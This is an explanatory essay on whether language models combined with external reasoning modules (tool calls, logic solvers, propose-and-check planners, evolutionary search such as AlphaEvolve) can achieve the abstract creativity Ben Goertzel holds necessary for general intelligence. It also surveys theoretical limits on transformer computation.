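# Can language models with external reasoning modules achieve the abstract creativity needed for general intelligence?

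## The claim about hybrid systems and general intelligence

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further for particular tasks. Chat systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on language models. Developers now routinely build hybrid systems, which connect a language model to other programs such as calculators, code interpreters, logic solvers and proof checkers.

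Researchers disagree about whether hybrid systems can achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including in situations unlike those in its training. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI researcher who helped bring the term into use, argued in 2023 and again in 2026 that hybrids centred on a language model are very useful but will not achieve AGI. Part of his argument is that neither the model nor the attached programs supply abstract creativity, the ability to form new concepts and conjectures.

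### Language models, chains of thought and reasoning modules

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the following quantity small over an enormous body of text:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

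Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next, and $L$ is low when the model gave that token a high probability. To produce text, the software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Good prediction requires factual knowledge as well as grammar. For example, nobody can reliably complete "the capital of Mongolia is" without knowing the capital, so a model that predicts well across the whole internet must have learned many such facts.

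Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position can draw information from the positions before it. *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), the proceedings of a workshop on logic programming, reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer does a similar amount of sequential work for each token, however hard the question is. It can do more work on a question by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text produced before the answer. Each written token becomes input for the next step, so a longer chain gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results.

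Prediction is only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, people or a program score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program can do the scoring, as with a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test, developers can repeat the cycle a huge number of times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, credits the result to a combination of pretraining (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment work. The term "next-word predictor", common among critics, accurately describes how a model produces text but covers only part of its training.

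A reasoning module is a program outside the language model that computes, searches, deduces or checks. *Tools Are All You Need*, a paper in the same workshop proceedings by Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, has a small example. Kautz set GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a puzzle about three houses in a row with three owners and three pets. The clues were that the cat belongs to Alice, that the dog does not live next door to the cat, and that Charles lives somewhere to the right of Alice. GPT-4 worked through the cases in a chain of thought and wrote down an arrangement that fit every clue, but then discarded it for one with the dog next door to the cat. Kautz then gave it instructions for calling a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. GPT-4 translated the puzzle into a formula, the solver deduced a valid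 arrangement, and GPT-4 translated the result back into English.

### What Goertzel means by general intelligence

Goertzel used "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a 2005 book of research papers, and the term spread from there, although the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it earlier. It has never had one precise definition. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) takes it to mean, roughly, a system whose intelligence is not tied to a fixed set of tasks, and which can interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world and apply what it has learned in contexts qualitatively very different from those it has seen. The last of these abilities is the most important. In a 2025 comment reproduced in Marcus's *AGI versus “broad, shallow intelligence”*, Goertzel again emphasised human-like generalisation "to very different situations", and added that no system centred on a language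 model came remotely close to it.

He also defines a stricter target, "human-capable" AGI, which is at least as good as people in each major dimension of human intelligence. A system that lacks even one of these capacities fails the standard, however strong it is in the others. He prefers the term to the usual "human-level" because machines already multiply large numbers far better than anyone, so a system that at least matched people in every area would surpass them in many.

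Under these definitions, Goertzel classed the language models of 2023 as narrow AI with an unusually wide scope. Their range was broader than any one person's, but it was limited to the kinds of tasks people had already put on the internet. He argued that human intelligence is more open-ended, which is why the internet now contains so much that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. This comparison is not quite fair, because it sets one model against the work of the whole species over a century, and very few individuals invent a new kind of task. Goertzel also holds that individual people adapt far better than the models do, and that version of the claim could be tested.

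The answer changes under looser definitions of AGI. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed judging machines by whether they could do most of the jobs people do for pay, and Goertzel conceded that a somewhat better grounded language-model system, with suitable interfaces, might come quite close to meeting that sort of criterion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came with language itself. He said the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition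 or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Some of the disagreement over whether hybrids "reach AGI" is therefore about what the term means. The criteria of generalising to very different contexts and matching people on every major dimension are at least definite enough to argue about.

### Goertzel's position in 2023

Goertzel's criticism of language models also covers model-centred hybrids, which attach tools such as a calculator or a logic engine to a language model but keep the model as the main coordinator of the other parts and the main point of contact with the user. A language model combined with Wolfram Alpha, an engine that computes answers from formulas and curated data, counts if it meets those conditions. He excluded systems in which the model is one of several components and not the main one, as well as future models with radically new internals, such as a replacement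 for the standard learning algorithm. He admitted that the boundary was vague, but saw no borderline cases at the time.

He argues that this class of system is not a route to human-capable AGI "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources". This is weaker than a claim of impossibility, because it allows that some absurdly large model might manage it. Fundamentally, he objects that a language model stores knowledge as a huge collection of special cases, and that attaching other tools does not change this.

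Goertzel still saw uses for language models. When his team, which was working on a music search engine, asked them for songs directly, the results were erratic. A request for instrumental pop with no vocals, for example, returned songs with prominent singing. The team then had the model translate each request into descriptive tags, such as mood and type of voice, and passed those to a dedicated music search engine. This worked well. Goertzel expected this pattern, in which the language model turns loose requests into structured input for conventional software, to revolutionise professional applications. But he thought most of the general intelligence in the system came from the human designer who had worked out what each part was good for. He wrote that a system able to assemble such an application by itself from a one-sentence request would be a step towards human-capable AGI, at least in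 the domain of app design. He also thought it plausible that language models would be a significant component of an eventual AGI, with something else in the central role.

### What has changed since, and what he says now

Goertzel examined GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which later systems have far surpassed. In 2023 he cited a set of university-level science problems on which the best models with plug-in tools scored no more than 36 per cent, and said he found it intuitively clear that no variation on transformers would reach the level of PhD research in complex multi-step reasoning. Later results in mathematics contradict that forecast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) recounts how AI systems helped produce a machine-verified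 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code also now routinely handle the one-sentence request for a working application.

Goertzel warned readers that any particular failure he listed might soon disappear, and said he was interested in the pattern of successes and confusions across the whole class. So the outdated examples alone do not refute him. The failed forecast about research-level reasoning is stronger evidence against him, because it was a prediction about the class.

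Goertzel still holds this conclusion, but some of his reasons have changed. In a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he granted that connecting a language model in a loop with a code interpreter or proof verifier gives it a grounding in reality that it otherwise lacks, and that external memory also helps. But he said that just adding these tools "doesn't go far enough". One reason he gave is that developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so it doesn't keep learning as a brain does. The other is creativity, which he said companies aren't trying to solve because they can make plenty of money without it. He now describes the language model as a "knowledge oracle" for another system to consult, and he expects human-level AGI around 2029 from designs that combine language models with older ideas from AI research.

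His verdict on creativity has hardly changed from one generation of models to the next, though the systems themselves have changed a great deal. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* quotes an essay in which he praised that model as a remarkable technical achievement but denied that it had any "creative and inventive spark". After trying GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told Musser that it did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that the spark was still missing. His judgement may have stayed the same because he has identified something fundamental, or because it is too loosely tied to observable results for progress to change it. We cannot determine which from an expert's impression of using a model.

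### The main camps

Kautz takes the most favourable view of tools. He holds that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for "true" intelligence, though he does not say AGI. In his view, the model handles the fast, effortless thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called Type I, and the tools can take over slow, deliberate Type II thinking. He says intelligence consists of these two types of thinking and consciousness, without listing creativity separately, so he and Goertzel are partly arguing about different things.

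Goertzel places himself in the middle, with the language model as a valuable component but not the centre.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, said in 2023 that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He wants systems that learn to predict the physical world instead. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he accepts that language models write code and pass the bar exam, but points out that we still don't have domestic robots or fully self-driving cars.

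Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is closest to the camp that thinks AGI needs neuro-symbolic design, in which neural networks work together with explicit symbols and rules. He describes language models as having "broad, shallow intelligence", meaning that they can attempt almost any problem, but not reliably, and without reasoning through the concepts behind the words. This camp overlaps with the first, since a language model that calls a logic solver is also a neural network working with symbols. Kautz titled his workshop talk "Neuro-symbolic AI, or Are We Already There?" The two camps disagree about whether it is enough for the network to call on the symbolic part when needed, or whether explicit concepts have to be built into the system's reasoning.

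### Three claims in one

Goertzel claims that hybrids centred on a language model fall short of general intelligence, that their modules still add a great deal, and that a lack of abstract creativity is one reason they fall short. Evidence can count against any one of these claims without counting against the others.

Tests of current systems can show whether any of them generalises widely or matches people in every area today. Goertzel's claim is a forecast that no hybrid centred on a language model will ever do so with realistic computing power. These tests cannot settle that forecast, though confidence in it should fall each time a predicted barrier is overcome.

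Hardly anyone disputes that modules help, and this can be checked directly by running the same model on the same problems with and without the module. How they help is more open to argument. A solver can correct a faulty deduction, but it is harder to establish whether a module can also help produce the idea in the first place.

The claim about creativity needs the most support because it is meant to explain why hybrids fall short of general intelligence. It holds only if general intelligence requires abstract creativity, hybrids lack it, and that lack is part of the reason they fall short. The human-capable standard requires creativity almost by definition, since people are creative and the standard covers every major dimension of their intelligence. It is less clear how much creativity the standard requires. An ordinary person who finds a new approach when a familiar method stops working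 needs far less creativity than someone who founds a branch of mathematics, and critics of language models do not always say which they mean. The explanation could also be wrong even if hybrids do fall short, because they could lack something else, such as memory. A hybrid that invented new mathematics every day but forgot it by the next morning would still not be human-capable AGI.

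## How a language model is connected to a reasoning module

A language model can only read and write text, so a hybrid system needs an ordinary program to carry messages between the model and the reasoning module. That program looks for a request in the model's output, passes it to the module and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. Researchers have developed four main designs that work this way.

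| Connection | What the model writes | What the module does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A query or a short program | Looks something up or computes it | The result, as text |
| Translation | The problem, in a formal language | Deduces the answer | An answer or an error message |
| Propose and check | A complete candidate answer | Tests it against fixed rules | Acceptance, or reasons for rejection |
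| Evolutionary search | Changes to a program | Runs the program and scores it | The best programs so far, with their scores |

Many systems combine a language model with a reasoning module. For the argument about creativity, it matters which part of each design produces a new idea and which only computes or tests.

### Tool calls

Kautz's experiment with GPT-4, in the workshop proceedings edited by Nerode and Liu, shows that a language model can call a tool with little added software. Kautz told GPT-4 in plain English that when it wanted to solve a logical formula, it should write SOLVE followed by the formula in square brackets, and that the next thing it read would be the result. A small program scanned GPT-4's output for that word, converted the formula into the form that solvers accept, ran the solver Kissat and pasted the result into the conversation. GPT-4 then continued writing with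 the result in its context. It learned the procedure from one paragraph of instructions, with no change to its parameters.

Most tool calls are more mundane. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT for the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. On its own, the model generates a likely-looking number, which may be wrong. With the Wolfram Alpha extension, it turns the question into a lookup and reports the result. A code interpreter is more flexible, because the model can write a program for a calculation that nobody has prepared in advance. The interpreter runs the program and returns its output, or an error message if the program crashes. Belle explains in *Beyond Large Language Models* that the model can then calculate mathematical relationships instead of guessing at them, or run a simulation and check the output.

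Chameleon, a research system from 2023, extended this to chains of tools. A language model read the question and a list of tools, such as web search, image recognisers and Python functions, and wrote out the whole sequence of calls before any ran. Current coding agents usually choose each step after reading the result of the last one, so they can change the plan when a step fails.

A language model can make mistakes even when its tool works correctly. It may answer from memory when it should have used the tool, send the tool the wrong query, or misread the result. An interpreter will also run a program whose logic is wrong. If the model confuses simple with compound interest, the interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly but return the wrong sum.

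The model supplies the idea here, since it decides what is worth computing and how to compute it. The interpreter doesn't evaluate the idea beyond reporting when a program fails to run. A result can still lead to a new idea, such as when a table of computed values contains an unexpected pattern, but the model has to notice the pattern.

### Translation into a formal language

A model that writes a program has to work out how to solve the problem. With a logic solver, it only has to describe the problem, and the solver finds the answer. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the model first rewrites the problem in a formal language. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, for example, it gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and turns "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into blue_book > yellow_book. A solver then deduces the answer, and the deduction is guaranteed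 to be right if the translation is right. Either the model or a simple set of rules puts the answer back into English. Logic-LM had four formal languages, each with its own solver, for different types of problem.

One of Kautz's puzzles shows both how this works and how it fails. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, but Anne's marital status is unknown. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person.

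Let $J$, $A$ and $G$ stand for "Jack is married", "Anne is married" and "George is married". The clues say that $J$ is true and $G$ is false. A married person is looking at an unmarried one if either Jack is married and Anne is not, or Anne is married and George is not:

$$C = (J \land \neg A) \lor (A \land \neg G)$$

A satisfiability solver can only report whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. To find out whether $C$ must hold, the model therefore has to ask whether the clues could be true while $C$ is false:

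$$J \land \neg G \land \neg C$$

The solver returned "unsatisfiable" for this formula. For $C$ to be false, Anne would have to be married, because Jack is married, and also unmarried, because George is unmarried. She cannot be both, so $C$ must be true and the answer to the puzzle is yes.

GPT-4 at first left out the negation of $C$ and wrote, in effect, $J \land \neg G \land C$. Any correct solver will find this satisfiable, for example if Anne is unmarried. But that shows only that a married person *could* be looking at an unmarried one, not that one must be. In this puzzle a careless reader would still arrive at the correct answer, "yes", and miss the mistake. Without the clue about George, the same mistranslation would give a wrong answer, because $J \land C$ is satisfiable but the conclusion no longer follows, since all three people might be married.

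Kautz fixed the problem by explaining to GPT-4 how to turn a deduction question into a satisfiability question. In another puzzle, about four ambassadors and their ties and specialities, GPT-4 left out the unstated rule that no two of them share a tie or speciality, so Kautz added a description of that family of puzzles to the instructions. The solver worked correctly in both cases, but a person had to notice that GPT-4 had given it the wrong problem.

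On a set of puzzles about putting objects in order, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent with a chain of thought and 88 per cent with Logic-LM. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, the scores were 35 and 43 per cent. Logic-LM's advantage grew with the number of deductions a problem needed. But on one set of simple, artificially generated problems, GPT-4 did better with a chain of thought, scoring 99 per cent against 83 with Logic-LM.

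The law school questions were hard mainly because GPT-4 struggled to translate them into formulas. Only 33 per cent of its formulas would run, and for the rest Logic-LM fell back on the model's own chain of thought. When a formula did run, the answer was correct only 60 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues traced some errors to misread words, such as confusing "above" with "below", which reversed the order of two people. Others came from a poor choice of concepts. In one problem, GPT-4 represented the eastern wild turkey as a particular object instead of a category, and the formula did not connect properly with the other facts.

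Logic-LM also sent the solver's error messages back to the model so it could revise its formulas. On a set of problems written by experts, this raised the share of GPT-4's formulas that would run from 80 to 86 per cent, but their accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. The solver can detect syntax errors, but it can't detect a change of meaning because it doesn't receive the English original. More recent models may well make fewer translation errors than GPT-4 did in 2023, but a solver that receives only the formula still can't detect the ones that change the meaning.

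In this design, the solver can derive a consequence that neither the user nor the model had found, but it works only with the terms in the formula. In the puzzle about Anne, somebody first has to recognize the need to reason about marital status. When a problem calls for a concept that isn't in its description, the model or a person has to supply it.

### Propose and check

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks translation is too small a role for a language model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that the models of the time could not plan reliably or check their own plans, but were a rich source of approximate ideas. In the LLM-Modulo design, the model guesses a complete plan and "critics", mostly ordinary programs, test it. This also avoids a limitation of solvers,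 which can only take problems that fit their formal language. Each critic can check one aspect of a plan, and developers can add more as needed.

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, applied the design to travel planning. One request was for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400 to spend. The system worked as follows:

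1. The model receives the request, along with information about flights, hotels and restaurants, and writes an itinerary.
2. A further call to the model converts the itinerary into a structured form that programs can read.
3. The critics check the format, then common-sense requirements such as a variety of restaurants, then fixed constraints such as the budget and type of room.
4. Each critic that finds a fault returns a description of it. A controller adds these descriptions to the original request, and the model tries again.
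5. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or after ten rounds.

With this loop, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on 180 requests rose from 4.4 to 20.6 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from zero to 5 per cent, but never exceeded 2.8 per cent when it had only one group of critics at a time. GPT-4 Turbo also helped to build its own critics, writing code for many of them that needed only minor corrections.

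Kambhampati and colleagues report larger gains on classical planning puzzles. Blocks World, a standard test, asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. When a plan-checking program named VAL returned errors to the model, success rose to 82 per cent within 15 rounds. It reached 70 per cent on a set of delivery problems, but only about 10 per cent on a disguised version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects. VAL worked just as well on the disguised version, but the model rarely proposed a valid plan.

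The same design worked better with a stronger model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows its success rate and the total cost of running each set of problems.

| Problems | Model alone | With checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
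| Hard Blocks World (110) | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing game (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
| Hard graph colouring (50) | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

These figures compare a single attempt with as many as ten. A reliable checker would raise the success rate even if its only feedback were "try again", because it would accept a correct answer whenever the model produced one. Valmeekam and colleagues could not tell how o1 used the criticism, since OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. So the gains show that checking combined with repeated attempts helps, but not how much the reasons for rejection contributed.

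Some language models can now plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new planning problems, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks, and did not let them use any tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. It sometimes recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight kinds of problem even with the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it had with the original names. The conventional program still solved more problems of some kinds, including Sokoban, and used far less computing power.

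Corrêa and colleagues still used VAL to confirm every plan, because a model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) emphasises that every solution an LLM-Modulo system returns has passed its critics. This guarantee covers only what the critics test, so a travel itinerary can pass them all and still make for a bad holiday. The system is also not guaranteed to find a solution, because the model may never propose one.

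Mathematicians use a similar loop with Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The model writes a proof, Lean reports the steps that fail, and the model revises them. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems, combines a language model with a search through Lean proofs. Lean can't check whether the formal statement of a theorem means what the mathematician intended, so a mistranslated theorem can have a valid proof, just as GPT-4's mistranslated puzzle could have a valid answer.

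In this design the idea normally comes from the model, and the checker only tests it. An exception in Kambhampati's framework is a "constructive" critic, which suggests a change to part of the plan. If a critic contains a planning program, some of the new content can come from the module. An ordinary checker makes it practical for the model to propose unlikely ideas, because it rejects the bad ones. But the model must still produce some good proposals. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that a generator of random text might eventually produce a correct plan, but too rarely to be useful.

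### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search scores each candidate solution instead of passing or failing it, and keeps searching for higher scores. This is more useful when the aim is to beat the best known result, because there is no pass mark to check against. Google DeepMind developed two well-known evolutionary search systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure. A user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

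1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often on easy tests first so that bad versions drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database, where a high score makes it more likely to serve as a starting point later.

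The evolving program can search for an answer instead of being the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics, mostly evolved search programs of this kind. The evaluator gave each program a fixed amount of time and scored the best object it found. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, then only has to design the search method, and ordinary computers can run that method many times with little compute.

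FunSearch's best-known result concerned cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. It also discovered new rules for packing items into bins.

AlphaEvolve's most famous discovery was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. Applying a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 twice over takes 49. A scheme with $r$ multiplications has the form

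$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

where $L_s(A)$ and $R_s(B)$ are weighted sums of the entries of the two matrices. Each term needs one multiplication of these sums, and $P_s$ specifies where the product goes in the result. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with $r = 48$ that works for complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives 48 as the best known value, which researchers have since also reached with rational numbers, and lists 47 as an unsolved problem.

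Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a larger improvement. Researchers needed networks with an extreme combination of properties to show that a certain problem is hard for computers. Earlier computer searches had found such networks with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found some with as many as 163.

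By May 2026 people were using AlphaEvolve well beyond mathematics. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system improved a neural network for managing electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which it found workable solutions from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. It also designed quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao said such tools let mathematicians quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find rigorous proofs.

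The source of an idea is harder to identify in evolutionary search than in a single exchange between model and checker. The model proposes every change to the code, and the evaluator contains no ideas about how to solve the problem. But the evaluator's scores determine which changes are kept as starting points for later ones, so the final program may combine changes that the model never proposed together. In one matrix multiplication example, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a set of far-reaching changes took 15 successive mutations.

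The quality of the model's proposals seems to matter more in AlphaEvolve than it did in FunSearch. FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples, and its results improve with a better model. We would expect this if the model contributes useful ideas and not just random variation. However, AlphaEvolve also gives the model much more information in each prompt, so the model is not the only difference between the two systems.

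People also choose the problem, write the evaluator and decide whether to evolve the answer directly or a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the problem. The evaluator is the main limitation. AlphaEvolve can't work on tasks that need a person to carry out an experiment, and if the score is a poor measure of what the user wants, the search will still optimize for the score.

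Researchers have continued to use the original design in 2026. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve to look for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. Others have begun to give the model control of the search. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program selects which earlier attempt to build on, and the model only proposes the next change. *AgentDiscover* (October 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files, does both. The agent looks through a database of past attempts, chooses what to try next and submits its work to an outside verifier for a score. The system periodically clears the agent's working context, which saves money and helps it find new ideas.

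This change affects which results count as evidence about Goertzel's claim, which covers only hybrids that the language model coordinates. AlphaEvolve is a borderline case because a conventional evolutionary algorithm coordinates it. AgentDiscover fits his description much better, so an original discovery by a system like it would be more direct evidence against his claim.

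## What outside memory, computation and checking add

A module is worth attaching only if it supplies something the language model lacks. Theorists have studied in detail what a transformer lacks when it must answer without writing intermediate text. Its fixed number of layers then limits how many sequential steps it can take.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A person can do this for a string of any length by reading from left to right and remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. The same task comes up in logic, where the truth of "not not not A" depends on whether the number of negations is even.

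Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a simplified transformer must fail on long strings at parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Attention lets each position in a transformer draw information from others, and in the simplified version each attention unit looks only at the position it scores highest. Hahn showed that a small share of the bits can always be set so that they capture almost all of this attention. The answer then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however many there are. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so the transformer must get some strings wrong. A similar argument applies to checking whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket.

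Hahn's result is weaker for the soft attention that real language models use, which blends information from all positions. Changing one symbol out of $n$ shifts the final internal state by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, so on long strings the transformer cannot make confidently different predictions for even and odd. Hahn also pointed out that these limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and that for any maximum length one could construct a transformer that makes no mistakes. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) showed that two layers of soft attention are enough to generate correctly nested brackets if the depth of nesting is limited, as it is in ordinary sentences.

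In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) found a more general limit by comparing transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which tests whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are on. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have realistically limited precision, and it answers without intermediate steps, it can compute only what threshold circuits of constant depth can compute.

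This limit does not exclude parity. For each even number $k$, a few gates can test whether exactly $k$ bits are on, and a final gate can test whether any of those tests succeeded. A longer string needs a wider circuit but not a deeper one. The limit probably excludes tasks in which each step depends on the one before and there is no parallel shortcut. Examples include working out the order of five cups after a long list of shuffles, solving systems of linear equations, planning, and the satisfiability problems that Kautz had GPT-4 hand to a solver. These exclusions rest on conjectures in complexity theory that nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers efficient to train at very large scale, and suggest that any equally parallel design would share it.

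### How intermediate text and outside memory remove the limit

A chain of thought makes parity easy. The model writes "odd" or "even" after each bit, and each new word depends only on the previous word and the next bit. For the string 1011, it writes "odd, odd, even, odd". A longer string gets a longer chain, so the model can take more steps in sequence.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds for chains of different lengths. The last row of the table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

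| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what constant-depth threshold circuits can |
| About $\log n$ | Little more, if anything |
| About $n$ | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as shuffling the cups |
| Up to a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly what an ordinary computer can in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Any algorithm |

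The third and fourth rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. But according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers have now also proved the last row for ordinary soft attention. Results from training experiments match the theory. In the 2024 paper *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers, at combining permutations, which is the cup problem in mathematical form.

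Outside memory has a similar effect. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a simple store of named values. A short program fetched an instruction from the store, gave it to the model, saved any values the reply assigned, and repeated the cycle. Schuurmans wrote instructions that made this system imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any algorithm if it has enough memory. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so the proof only required checking that the model replied correctly in 29 cases.

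The model's parameters did not change, but it was difficult to get the model to respond as required. Several other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), concluded that a language model does not need outside memory to be computationally universal, although memory has practical benefits.

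So no mathematical barrier prevents a hybrid from running whatever algorithm general intelligence might require. This is a weak point in favour of hybrids, because the same is true of an ordinary laptop. Somebody or something has to find the algorithm, and in Schuurmans's demonstration a person wrote it. Goertzel, who cites both Hahn and Schuurmans, also gives the formal limits little weight. He calls their relation to the practical failures of language models "fairly indirect", since systems far less powerful than a universal computer could do most of the tasks that the models of 2023 got wrong.

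### What a transformer can represent and what it learns

Transformers with soft attention can represent parity if their parameters have the right values, but in practice training fails to find those values for long strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the explanation. Functions that depend on every bit, like parity, occupy a vanishingly small region of the parameter space, and the random values training starts from will almost certainly fall outside it. For long enough inputs, this is true even of a function that just reports the first bit. Transformers do reliably learn to tell whether most of the bits are ones, since changing one bit rarely changes that answer.

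*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) adds that the solutions become more fragile as strings get longer, so that a slight change to the parameters ruins them. A chain of thought greatly reduces this fragility, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). Writing out intermediate steps therefore gives the model more computation and also makes a procedure easier to learn.

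A code interpreter helps even more, because the model does not have to learn parity if it can write a one-line program to count the ones. Its training text contains many descriptions of that procedure. This advantage disappears when nobody has described a suitable procedure and the model has to devise one.

### How errors build up over a long argument

In 2023, Goertzel's main objection to long reasoning by language models was that it was unreliable. He wrote that "bullshit compounds multiplicatively" through the stages of a complex argument. Each step by the models of the time had a decent chance of being plausible nonsense, which would probably make everything after it useless.

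If each step in an argument is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, an argument of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 50 steps at 98 per cent each, this is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent.

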